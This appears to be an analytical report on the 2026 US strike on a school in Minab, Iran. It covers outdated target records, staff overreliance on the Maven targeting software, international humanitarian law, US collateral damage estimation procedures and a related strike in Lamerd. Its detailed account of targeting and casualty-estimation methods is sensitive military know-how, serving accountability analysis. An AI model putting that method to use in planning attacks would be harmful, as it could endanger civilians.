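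Senior commanders may also have received explicit warnings. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a CNN report that they bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the claim, though the reporting is CNN's. If the claim is true, the reviewers did not have to discover the problem themselves. They could have looked up when each flagged target was last checked and held back the old ones until an analyst had seen a fresh image. It is unclear whether a warning applied specifically to the Minab site or to a large group of Iranian targets, which affects how blameworthy it was to ignore it.

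The site then entered the Maven Smart System, still classified as an IRGC facility. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, and the IRGC's naval division was high on CENTCOM's list. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the Minab site. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims. In the lead-up to the attack on Iran, much of this work took several minutes.

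A reviewer at this stage would presumably have seen a point on a map with a military label, among others labelled similarly. Twelve of the thirteen structures were in the IRGC compound, so the thirteenth would have looked consistent with its neighbours. She could have caught the error by asking where the label came from and how old it was. Checking that striking the site served the commander's aims would not have helped, because it would have served them if the building had still belonged to the IRGC navy.

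### The checks that staff thought they had

Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, the officials said. It is unclear why they expected this. Someone who believes the software has already checked the age of a record has less reason to check it herself, and she will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is sound. But the absence of a warning can also mean that the system never checked. CENTCOM could have tested this before the war by entering a few records with known errors and seeing whether Maven flagged them.

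No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams heavily, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. The officials attributed the missing review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating how many civilians were present and developing less dangerous options. The mapping seems the most likely step to have revealed a school, but the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether the checks would have raised questions.

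The lawyers, commanders and launch crews at the later stages would have had little information beyond what earlier reviewers passed to them. Amnesty International cites US officials and the provincial governor as saying that the strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. and the missiles hit the school at 10.45. Orenstein puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. Someone watching the site that morning, or looking at an image from any recent school day, could have seen pupils there.

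Comparing the coordinates with a no-strike list would have stopped the attack only if the list included the school. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) recounts that the crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building that held insurgents. The hospital was on the no-fire list at headquarters, but commanders failed to compare the coordinates. They could have saved the hospital by checking the list, as the procedure required. The 2019 note about Minab was in a system that the targeting process did not draw on, so officers would have had to go beyond the procedure to find it.

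### Human error, software or institution

Early accounts attributed the strike mainly to human error. According to Just Security, the military investigators were reportedly considering in March whether human analysts, an AI-assisted geospatial targeting system, or both had failed, though officials called an AI error unlikely. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* relied on New York Times reporting and considered human error the key factor, while accepting that US forces had used Claude in the wider campaign.

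The officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times blamed an overreliance on AI, saying that staff trusted Maven to catch errors in the data. They did not claim that a model had misidentified the school as a naval building from an image. AI may therefore have contributed to the strike by making people think the data had been checked, even if no model made a mistake about the school. Arguments about whether "AI bombed the school" tend to conflate these claims, but evidence that staff relied too much on Maven does not show that a model misidentified the school.

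Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts supported the first claim, saying the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir has since built a function into Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

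The company's defence may well be correct as a matter of contract, because Maven could not have failed to perform a check for stale records if it had no such function. But the defence doesn't explain why so many users believed it did, or whether the company's own staff at CENTCOM headquarters, some of them former senior officers, knew of this belief and corrected it. The later addition of a check suggests that one was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

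Officials in the investigation preferred an institutional explanation, in which many small decisions added up, and this explanation fits the reported facts best. The strike happened because the old record was wrong and every later step relied on it. Moving the 2019 note into the main database would have corrected the record, and even without that correction, a later reviewer would probably have caught the error if required to look at a recent image. "Human error" is also accurate, since people made each of these decisions, but a more careful person in any one role might have changed little without stepping outside the normal process.

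This explanation warrants some caution, because an account in which everybody contributed a little is convenient for an organisation that would rather not discipline anyone. If CNN's report is right, one contribution was substantial, since a particular officer decided to override a warning.

### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council established in 2022, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, and the report does not bind any state.

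Under IHL, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. In the mission's view, the strike was indiscriminate because the United States chose the building without establishing that it was military, even though the guided missile hit the building it was aimed at.

The mission also concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The mission said this went beyond negligence, which means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Recklessness means knowingly taking the risk, so the finding needs evidence that someone involved in the decision knew of the danger.

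Gabor Rona, a specialist in IHL, writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its conclusion of war crimes convincing. The US government rejected the findings. The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the report no credibility because it comes from a body that the administration has left. Neither reply, as Gulf News quotes them, addresses the evidence on verification.

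Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, which the facts reported elsewhere support to different degrees. The 2019 note helps show that the military as a whole could have known, but it was in a separate system and the officers who approved the strike may never have seen it. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed are much stronger evidence, because a commander who dismisses a warning has seen it. However, they prove awareness of the risk at Minab only if they were specific enough.

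Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets after reading a general warning that the records are old, and each record has a 1 per cent chance of describing a building that has since become civilian. The risk at any one building is small, but she should expect about ten of the strikes to hit civilian buildings. Whether she knew of a "substantial" risk depends on whether one considers a single strike or the whole list, and the law on recklessness developed mostly around single attacks. A warning on the Minab record itself would avoid this problem because it would concern the risk at that particular building.

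### The reported intelligence about a commander

According to Reuters' summary of the UN report, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian military commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately before the strike. Most accounts of stale data do not include this detail. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to the Los Angeles Times spoke of an old classification and did not mention a commander.

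The two accounts are compatible if "the site" means the whole naval base. The report that a commander was there could then explain why CENTCOM wanted to hit the base in the first hour of the war, and the old record would explain why one weapon was aimed at the school. The record might also have made the report seem more credible, because an analyst who hears that a commander is at the base will look for him in the buildings that the database lists as military.

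If the intelligence instead placed the commander inside the school itself, he would still have been a lawful target, because a military commander is one wherever he is. The attackers would have needed to confirm his presence and then ask whether the expected harm to the children was excessive. An outdated description of the building would matter less for confirming his presence, but it could still lead the attackers to leave the pupils out of their assessment of harm. The mission's legal conclusion fits the first version better, since Reuters also reports that the mission faulted the United States for failing to update its targeting intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective. But this is an inference from Reuters' paraphrase, and the point will remain open until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

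In either version, a reviewer needed to check separately whether a commander was at the base and what each building on or near it was for, because fresh intelligence about his location cannot substitute for an accurate map of the buildings, or vice versa.

### Whether an honest mistake breaks the law

President Trump said in June that nobody had purposefully attacked a girls' school. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also denied that US forces had deliberately targeted the school. Even if they are right, the strike was not necessarily lawful. Lawyers disagree about how a mistake of fact affects the rule of distinction, which forbids directing attacks at civilian objects.

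On one view, the rule concerns what the attacker is trying to hit. So an officer who attacks a building that she honestly and reasonably believes is a naval headquarters has not breached the rule, even if the building turns out to be a school. The main argument for this view is that attackers can never be certain, and a rule that they could break despite doing everything right would give them no guidance. Older case law also gives the view some support. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge over the devastation of northern Norway. The judges thought that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but that he could honestly have concluded that it was from the facts as they appeared to him.

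The opposing view is that the rule protects schools regardless of what their attackers intend. On this view, a state that destroys a school breaches the rule, and its officers' beliefs matter only when a court considers punishing them. Victims can therefore claim reparation even when everyone was careful. The drawback is that a finding of breach no longer implies that anyone behaved badly, which may make states less willing to admit one.

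The choice between these views may not change the outcome for Minab, because even the more lenient one requires the mistake to be reasonable. The target was a fixed building, the changes to it were about nine years old, and anyone could buy images showing them. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare an old record with a recent image, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. CENTCOM might reasonably reply that it could not safely fly drones over southern Iran to get live video before destroying the air defences, but satellite images did not require drones.

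A third argument treats the failure to verify as a breach in its own right, whether or not the strike was a mistake. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that the United States independently violated Article 57 by approving a strike on a fixed installation without current, verified intelligence. The International Commission of Jurists told the Human Rights Council that the law prohibits a failure to take precautions just as it prohibits a direct attack. Human Rights Watch also holds that the US military had to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school.

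Suppose two officers each approve a target from a ten-year-old file without checking it. One missile hits a naval headquarters and the other hits a school. Only the second officer has killed civilians, but both have broken the duty to verify, because that duty concerns what they did before the strike.

This seems the most secure legal argument against the United States. It doesn't require proof of what any officer believed, only that a feasible check existed and nobody carried it out. Orenstein's version may go slightly too far if it means that the military must always keep every record current, since Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. For Minab, it is enough that an officer who is about to approve a strike must find out whether the record is current, and must not rely on it if she can't find out.

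### State responsibility, war crimes and dereliction of duty

A breach of IHL by the United States would not automatically make anyone a war criminal, and someone who committed no war crime might still deserve military punishment. These forms of responsibility differ mainly in the state of mind each requires. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated IHL, and their separate article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, discusses US accountability.

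A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. There is no general requirement of intent or negligence; whether either is needed depends on the rule in question. For the duty to verify targets, the only test is whether the attackers did what was feasible. State responsibility also doesn't require identifying a guilty individual, which suits a case like Minab, where one analyst knew of the changes, other people chose the target, and perhaps no single person knew enough to stop the strike. A state in breach owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate possible war crimes by its own forces, as Human Rights Watch points out.

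Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Press TV, reports that Iran has begun proceedings to enforce such a claim in the United States and four European countries. Both outlets belong to states hostile to the United States, but the report quotes a named Iranian vice-president. State immunity will be a serious obstacle to the European cases, because courts generally refuse to judge what another state's armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this immunity in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over crimes of the Second World War. The rule does not protect the United States in its own courts, but the main statute that lets people sue the federal government for injuries excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

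War crimes prosecutions are brought against individuals, so a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or intended. Human Rights Watch uses the customary standard, under which a serious violation is a war crime if the person acted deliberately or recklessly. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges likewise held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one but not a merely negligent one. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter. It covers intentional attacks on civilian objects and normally requires intent and knowledge, which most of the court's judges have taken to exclude recklessness. It also has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the UN mission's finding would not correspond directly to a charge there. Iran says it is considering taking the case to that court, though neither Iran nor the United States is a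 member.

Amnesty's analysis depends heavily on whether the attackers knew that the building was a school. If they did not, Amnesty considers the strike grossly negligent and a serious violation of IHL. If they knew and attacked without precautions such as striking at night, it considers the strike reckless and calls for a war crimes investigation. The mission's theory falls between these cases, because under it the attackers did not know that the building was a school but did know of a substantial risk that it was civilian.

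The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew about the changes but, as far as anyone has reported, did not decide on the strike. The officers who decided may not have known. A prosecutor cannot combine one person's knowledge with another's decision, so the strongest cases would be against any commanders who saw the warnings and overrode them. Charging superiors for failing to control their subordinates would not solve this problem, since that form of liability generally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

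Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence for US service members. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a certain duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Ordinary negligence is therefore enough. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a naval building could still be guilty if her duties included checking the age of the record and she neglected to do so.

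The difficult part is showing that the duty existed. Since the civilian-harm review was optional, omitting it was probably not dereliction in itself. A prosecutor would also struggle to blame an analyst for leaving a note in the wrong system if nobody had told her to put it elsewhere. The more loosely an institution defines its checks, the harder it is to hold anyone responsible for omitting them. A 15-6 inquiry can't convict anyone, but Prospect notes that it can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Its findings would be the natural place to look for what each officer was required to do.

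The Kunduz hospital attack, which killed 42 people, is a precedent for how the United States may treat the Minab strike. In 2016 the Pentagon acknowledged that some of those involved in the Kunduz attack had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement. It disciplined 16 service members, mostly through administrative measures, and filed no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then the head of CENTCOM, said the failures were not a war crime because they were unintentional. If the Pentagon takes the same position on Minab, that would not rebut the UN mission's allegation of recklessness, which does not require that anyone meant to hit a school.

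## Estimating direct harm to people and buildings near a target

A collateral damage estimate follows target verification and forecasts the weapon's direct effects on everything around the target. Direct effects are the harm that the weapon itself causes through blast, fragments, heat or collapse.

US forces follow Instruction 3160.01 of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to estimate collateral damage. The newest edition publicly available in full appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition but teaches the same five levels of analysis. The 2015 text is therefore probably a fair guide to the method, though some numbers and approval rules may have changed.

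### Five questions and five levels

Before any strike, staff must answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic chemicals in the area the weapon would affect? Could a different weapon or method avoid them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Would those casualties be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, or must a more senior commander decide?

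The analyst confirms that others have identified the target. According to a footnote in the 2015 text, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

To answer the second and third questions, she works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, she draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the result is "low" and she can normally stop. Otherwise she moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the hazard area smaller.

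| Level | Weapon | Risk allowed at the edge of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | A particular warhead, normally set to burst underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage to a building |
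| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier | No limit; the analyst estimates casualties |

People can therefore still be hurt when the result is "low". At the first three levels, a person just outside the hazard area may still have a nearly 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. Level 4 is meant to protect buildings instead, on the assumption that civilians are indoors and that earth or the target's own walls will absorb the fragments.

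The hazard radius combines the reach of the warhead with an allowance for two errors, which are how far the weapon may land from its aim point and how far the recorded coordinates may be from the true target. Each error is the radius of a circle that should contain 90 per cent of cases. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres. If a plan uses three weapons with independent errors, the chance that at least one lands outside the 90 per cent circle is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

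At level 5 the analyst turns to population tables, which give the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building by day, by night and during special events. For each affected building she calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The casualty factor must be either 1.0, for people outdoors and buildings that reach into the inner half of the hazard radius, or 0.25, for buildings that lie only in the outer half. If the target itself has both military and civilian uses, level 5 is compulsory, and the analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless intelligence shows otherwise.

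Under the 2015 rules, she then compares the total with a casualty cutoff in the rules of engagement. A total above the cutoff is "high", and the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated the decision. The US military dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch as saying that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for discussing acceptable civilian harm.

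The estimate informs the commander's decision but does not determine it. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes estimation as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". The US text likewise tells staff not to use the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

### A school beside a missile store

Suppose a missile store stands near a school with 240 pupils. During lessons, half of them are in the hazard area of the planned bomb, and each of those 120 has a 20 per cent chance of injury or death. The expected harm from a strike at that time is 24 pupils injured or killed. It falls to 0 if the strike takes place at night, when the school is empty, or uses a smaller weapon whose hazard area does not reach the school. If the school is missing from the data, the estimate is 0 regardless of the hour or the weapon.

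| Plan | Estimate the commander sees | Harm to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Large weapon, day, school recorded | 24 | 24 |
| Large weapon, night, school recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Small weapon, day, school recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Large weapon, day, school missing | 0 | 24 |

Three of these plans have an estimate of 0, but one of them would hurt 24 children, and a commander who sees only the number can't tell which. Because of the missing record, the analyst would also get a "low" result early and have no reason to look for a safer plan, so nobody would ask for a smaller weapon or a later hour.

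The official formula is cruder than this example. Suppose the school has 24,000 square feet of floor space and ten pupils per 1,000 square feet, and half the floor space is in the hazard area. The formula gives 30 casualties if the building reaches only the outer half of the radius and 120 if any part of it reaches the inner half. Moving the aim point a few metres closer could therefore quadruple the estimate while hardly changing the real danger.

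A reviewer who suspects a record is missing can still use the calculation. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an unlabelled building is a school like this one, the expected harm from a daytime strike is 2.4 pupils. That may justify waiting for a new image or striking at night.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the method's main exclusions in the instruction. The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it does not cover malfunctions. It leaves out pedestrians and passing cars that nobody could predict, but analysts must count predictable crowds, such as the spectators at a football match. It excludes secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off stored ammunition. It also does not require an estimate for many direct-fire guns, including aircraft guns of up to 105 mm like those on the gunship that hit the Kunduz hospital.

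The data assume rolling terrain with soft soil, but the hazard radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. According to the instruction, nobody has properly characterised the debris a blast throws out, although it has proved a significant danger in operations.

Most of these gaps make the estimate too low. Other features raise it, such as rounding up the radii and assuming the least accurate guidance system for a guided warhead. Only comparing estimates with the results of real strikes can show which effect is larger. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method using analysis of strikes. Defense Daily also quotes an argument for recalibrating the method wherever it systematically underestimates casualties. That would require reliable counts of the people harmed in past strikes.

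### How an object gets on or off a no-strike list

In the school example, the estimate is only right if someone has recorded the school. Each facility in the main US intelligence database has a code for its function, and 49610 is the code for ordinary schools. To start a no-strike list, staff search the database for a core set of codes, including those for schools, hospitals, dams and places of worship. Any error in the codes therefore carries over to the list, which may be why the list did not protect the school in Minab.

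Sports halls, theatres and blocks of flats are in a second, less sensitive category that the core search doesn't cover. A regional command can add them, but a basic list may include a school and leave out the sports hall next door.

Allies, other government departments and outside organisations can also report a site. The office responsible for that type of object checks and approves the entry under the supervision of the Defense Intelligence Agency. If the object is at risk, the command can list it before anyone has verified it. When a civilian facility is inside a military base, staff must record it separately and assume it is protected unless they confirm otherwise.

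An object can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can remove it from the no-strike list, and staff must record the date and the reason. Forces may skip this step if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the object.

When a building receives a "hostile" code, its civilian entry at first stays in the database. If the building shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the instruction advises staff to remove the civilian entry. This keeps the database tidy, but if the building is a school and pupils return in the thirteenth month, its only remaining entry describes a military target. The instruction recommends periodic reviews of such entries but does not require them.

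Staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. This keeps a listed school from becoming the target, but it doesn't protect the school from a bomb aimed at the building next door. To account for that risk, the analyst has to identify the school as being within the hazard area.

### Where AI enters and which inputs to test

AI can supply several inputs to a harm estimate. Image models can outline buildings and predict their use, other models can use phone data or video to estimate how many people are inside, and targeting software can propose a weapon and an aim point. Calculating the estimate from these inputs takes only multiplication and a lookup table.

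US analysts learn to estimate direct harm with a calculator or an electronic worksheet. The Joint Targeting School's five-day course includes an hour on automated estimation, but that hour comes after the exams and does not count towards qualification. A newly qualified analyst can therefore reproduce the software's arithmetic, but the exams have not tested whether she would notice a wrong input. Her unit must certify her before she works on real strikes, and it could test her ability to notice wrong inputs then.

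Under the 2015 instruction, commands are to use images no more than 90 days old. The force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set the same limits. If no recent image is available, the analyst can continue but must tell the commander about the added risk. According to a footnote, the rule sets no standard for refreshing the database. A building on last week's image may therefore carry a ten-year-old label, so a reviewer should ask for the dates of both the image and the label.

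**Function of each nearby building.** A gymnasium and a warehouse can look alike from above but have very different occupancy rates in the population tables. If software labels the invented school a warehouse with one worker per 2,000 square feet, the formula gives 2 casualties instead of 30. The reviewer should ask what evidence besides the roof's shape supports each label, starting with large buildings estimated to be nearly empty. She should also look for buildings the software has not outlined. Under the instruction, analysts may not ignore a structure because it is small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable.

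By default, occupancy estimates define "day" as morning to evening twilight, which is too coarse for a school that empties at one o'clock or a sports hall that fills at five. The Minab strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, so a model built on a Monday-to-Friday week would have shown an empty school. War also changes where people sleep, so a school that is normally empty at night may be sheltering displaced families.

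Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine also described software that estimated how many civilians were in a house. They said it started with a figure based on the building's size and registered residents, then reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population believed to have left. A house with ten registered residents in a half-empty district would be counted as holding five people, even if the family had taken in a dozen relatives. If the account is accurate, recent observation of the house would have been better evidence than a more precise calculation.

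The weapon model can be wrong, so the reviewer needs to know whether its hazard radius comes from combat results, tests or simulation, and whether any test conditions resemble those at the target. She can also vary the radius to see how much the estimate changes. If a slightly larger radius covers all of the hypothetical school, the expected harm doubles from 24 to 48, and the plan depends on a distance that nobody knows precisely.

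### Choosing the weapon and the hour

The duty to take feasible precautions under Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I covers the means of attack, chiefly weapons, and the methods, which include the hour, the angle of approach, the fuze setting and the aim point. Even if the missile store were important enough to justify harming 24 pupils, the attacker would have to use the smaller weapon or wait for night if either was feasible.

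The 2015 method does not always limit a strike to night. The instruction adds a "night attack only" restriction when the daytime casualty estimate exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 30, the daytime estimate of 24 and the night-time estimate of 0 both count as "low". An analyst can therefore follow the casualty rules correctly and put no limit on the hour, although the law may require one. The third opening question covers other methods, but a reviewer should check that someone has answered it for this strike.

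The safer option is not always feasible. A smaller weapon may fail to destroy the store and make a second strike necessary, or the missiles may leave before dark. These are good reasons to reject the safer option if they are true of the particular target. A general preference for the larger bomb does not justify rejecting it, so a reviewer should ask how likely the smaller weapon is to succeed and when the missiles are due to move.

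Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attacker who needs surprise may be unable to warn, but an hour's warning may still be possible when the target is a large military store, because the store is hard to empty in that time and a nearby school is not. A warning is effective only if it reaches civilians while they have time to leave and somewhere to go. Civilians who stay are still legally protected. Software that counts 90 per cent of the pupils as gone after a warning lowers the estimate from 24 to 2.4, so someone needs to check that they have left.

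Article 58 also requires the defender, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military objectives, to avoid placing them in or near densely populated areas, and to take other precautions against the effects of attacks. A government that keeps missiles beside a school has probably breached these duties, but the pupils still count in the attacker's estimate. The US method includes people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields, and anyone whose status is unknown. It excludes voluntary shields because it treats them as participants in the fighting, which many lawyers dispute.

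### The Lamerd strike

On 28 February 2026, the day of the Minab strike, missiles exploded over a sports hall, an elementary school and a residential area in Lamerd, a city several hundred miles from Minab. *Missile hit Iranian sports hall and school* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, gives a death toll of at least 21, citing local officials in Iranian media. The UN fact-finding mission counted 22 deaths. Iran's foreign ministry put the toll at 24 in May, according to Gujarat Samachar's *US Strike on Lamerd sports hall killed 24, was ‘calculated war crime’* (2026), but the ministry's August report listed at least 21.

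The United States denies any involvement. U.S. Central Command (2026) said its forces launched no strikes within 30 miles of Lamerd that day. It added that the weapon in the footage was not a Precision Strike Missile, a new US ballistic missile that is 13 feet long, because it looked about twice that length. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Says Iranian Missile, Not American Strike, Hit Sports Hall* reports Central Command's claim that an Iranian cruise missile hit the hall.

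Most outside analysis suggests the denial is wrong. Specialists at two defence intelligence firms told the BBC that the weapon's shape and length and the size of the explosions indicated the US missile, according to Common Dreams' *Children Among Those Killed by US With Mysterious New Weapon*. In a BBC follow-up archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, analysts matched the small, dense impact marks to a warhead that bursts in the air. One said he had seen nothing so sophisticated from an Iranian missile, but that there was little solid data on the Iranian model in question. *How America's new 'precision' missile appears to have left a deadly trail* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes an Airwars investigation that also questions the denial.

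*МИД Ирана опроверг применение кассетных боеприпасов против США*, in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, relays a New York Times report that an unnamed US official confirmed the missile's use at Lamerd. Yeung's (2026) *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* reports that the UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and concluded that it may have been a war crime. The evidence favours a US missile, but it consists mainly of footage and damage, and outsiders cannot check CENTCOM's launch records.

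Even if the missile was American, its intended target is unclear. An IRGC compound stands next to the hall. *Τον βαλλιστικό πύραυλο PrSM χρησιμοποίησαν για πρώτη φορά οι ΗΠΑ σε πλήγμα* (Sofokleous10, 2026), a Greek summary of the Times's analysis, reports that nobody has confirmed that the compound was the target or that the attack hit it. If US forces aimed at the compound, the deaths in the hall were incidental harm that an estimate should have forecast. If they aimed at the hall, they failed to verify the target properly. The UN mission seems to take the second view. *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports its finding that the United States targeted "clearly identifiable" civilian sites.

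If the compound was the target, an analyst could have found the school and the hall, and learned what each was for, without secret intelligence. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the compound from both buildings for at least 15 years, and online maps had long marked the hall as civilian.

The time of day would have mattered more. Siasat's *US PrSM missiles used in Iran’s Lamerd strike, 21 killed* summarises an August report by Iran's foreign ministry, *Crime at 5:10 pm*, which says that girls aged 14 to 16 were in the volleyball hall and 17 or 18 younger children were practising on a football field. These are the claims of a party to the war, though Sofokleous10 also describes social media posts showing that children used the site regularly. An analyst who checked only when lessons ended might have judged late afternoon a safe time to strike.

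The choice of weapon would have increased the danger. The missile is designed to burst just above its target and scatter tungsten pellets. According to the US instruction, an air burst reduces blast damage to buildings but increases the risk to unprotected people, and the casualty factor for people outdoors is 1.0. Analysts may leave out anyone shielded by a wall or another building. The Iranian report says that a pellet passed through a yard wall and killed a two-year-old girl. If true, the assumption that walls protect people can fail badly.

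The missile had finished prototype testing only the year before and had never been used in combat, so its hazard radius must have come from tests and models. Its expected accuracy is not public. One explosion was about 270 metres from the hall, and outsiders cannot tell whether it resulted from a miss, a second aim point or wrong coordinates.

If the compound was the target, there were probably safer ways to attack it. The war had begun that morning, so the attackers would not have lost the surprise of the opening attack by waiting a few hours until the children had gone home. A warhead that burst inside a building would have sent fewer fragments outside. Something urgent at the compound might have ruled out both options, but CENTCOM denies the strike and so has offered no such reason. Iran may have breached Article 58 by keeping a military compound beside a school and a sports hall.

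The Iranian figures of 21 dead and about 170 wounded give roughly 190 casualties, nine times the number of deaths. A reviewer comparing an estimate with the outcome needs the larger figure, because the US formula forecasts both dead and wounded. As long as CENTCOM denies the strike, it has little reason to make that comparison or to correct the new missile's hazard radius if evidence from Lamerd shows that the radius is too small.

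## Indirect and delayed effects of a strike

Indirect effects, also called reverberating effects, are harm that follows from the damage a strike does. If a bomb hits a power station and the blast kills two engineers, their deaths are a direct effect. If the town's water pumps then lose power and a child ten kilometres away falls ill from drinking river water, her illness is an indirect effect. A collateral damage estimate covers a hazard area around the power station, so it can include the engineers but not the child.

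Indirect effects are often slow, but they are defined by their cause rather than their timing. When a bomb sets off ammunition stored in a building, the harm from the second explosion is indirect because the ammunition causes it, even though the explosion may follow within a fraction of a second. A man's death from a fragment wound is a direct effect of the strike even if he dies a month later.

### From a power station to an outbreak of disease

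Suppose a power station supplies an army headquarters and a town of 100,000 people, and a planned strike would shut it down for ten days. The town's pumping station has a generator with 24 hours of fuel, and the water tower holds another 12 hours' supply, so the taps run dry after 36 hours. The hospital has three days of fuel for its own generators but only one day of water in its tank. It therefore runs out of water 60 hours after the strike, 12 hours before its generators run out of fuel. An analyst who checked only for generators would have thought the hospital was safe for the full three days.

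Suppose a strike cuts power to a town of 100,000 people. The sewage pumps stop, and people end up drinking from a river that contains untreated sewage. If 2,000 of them become seriously ill, and the hospital can treat them and 1 per cent die, there are 20 deaths. If the hospital has closed and 10 per cent die, there are 200. The power cut both causes the illness and prevents its treatment, so a reviewer who assesses these effects separately will underestimate the deaths.

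| Link | Evidence the reviewer needs | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Power station to pumps | Which line feeds the pumps; generator fuel | A second line; fuel deliveries |
| Pumps to taps | Size of the water tower; daily use | Rationing; wells; tanker trucks |
| Taps to hospital | Size of the tank; which treatments need water | Priority deliveries; moving patients |
| Taps to disease | What people will drink instead; recent outbreaks | Chlorine tablets; bottled water |

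Repair time affects every link in the chain of effects. If engineers restored the power within 36 hours, nobody in this town would lose water. A crew with spare parts may mend a cut line in a day or two, but a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. The reviewer therefore needs to know which part of the power station the weapon will hit.

The reviewer will seldom be sure that every link in the chain will hold. If each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the links are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 41 per cent. If the full chain would lead to 200 deaths, the expected number of deaths is still about 82. In practice the links are not independent. A fuel shortage would stop the generators at the pumping station and the hospital together, which makes the worst outcome more likely than 41 per cent.

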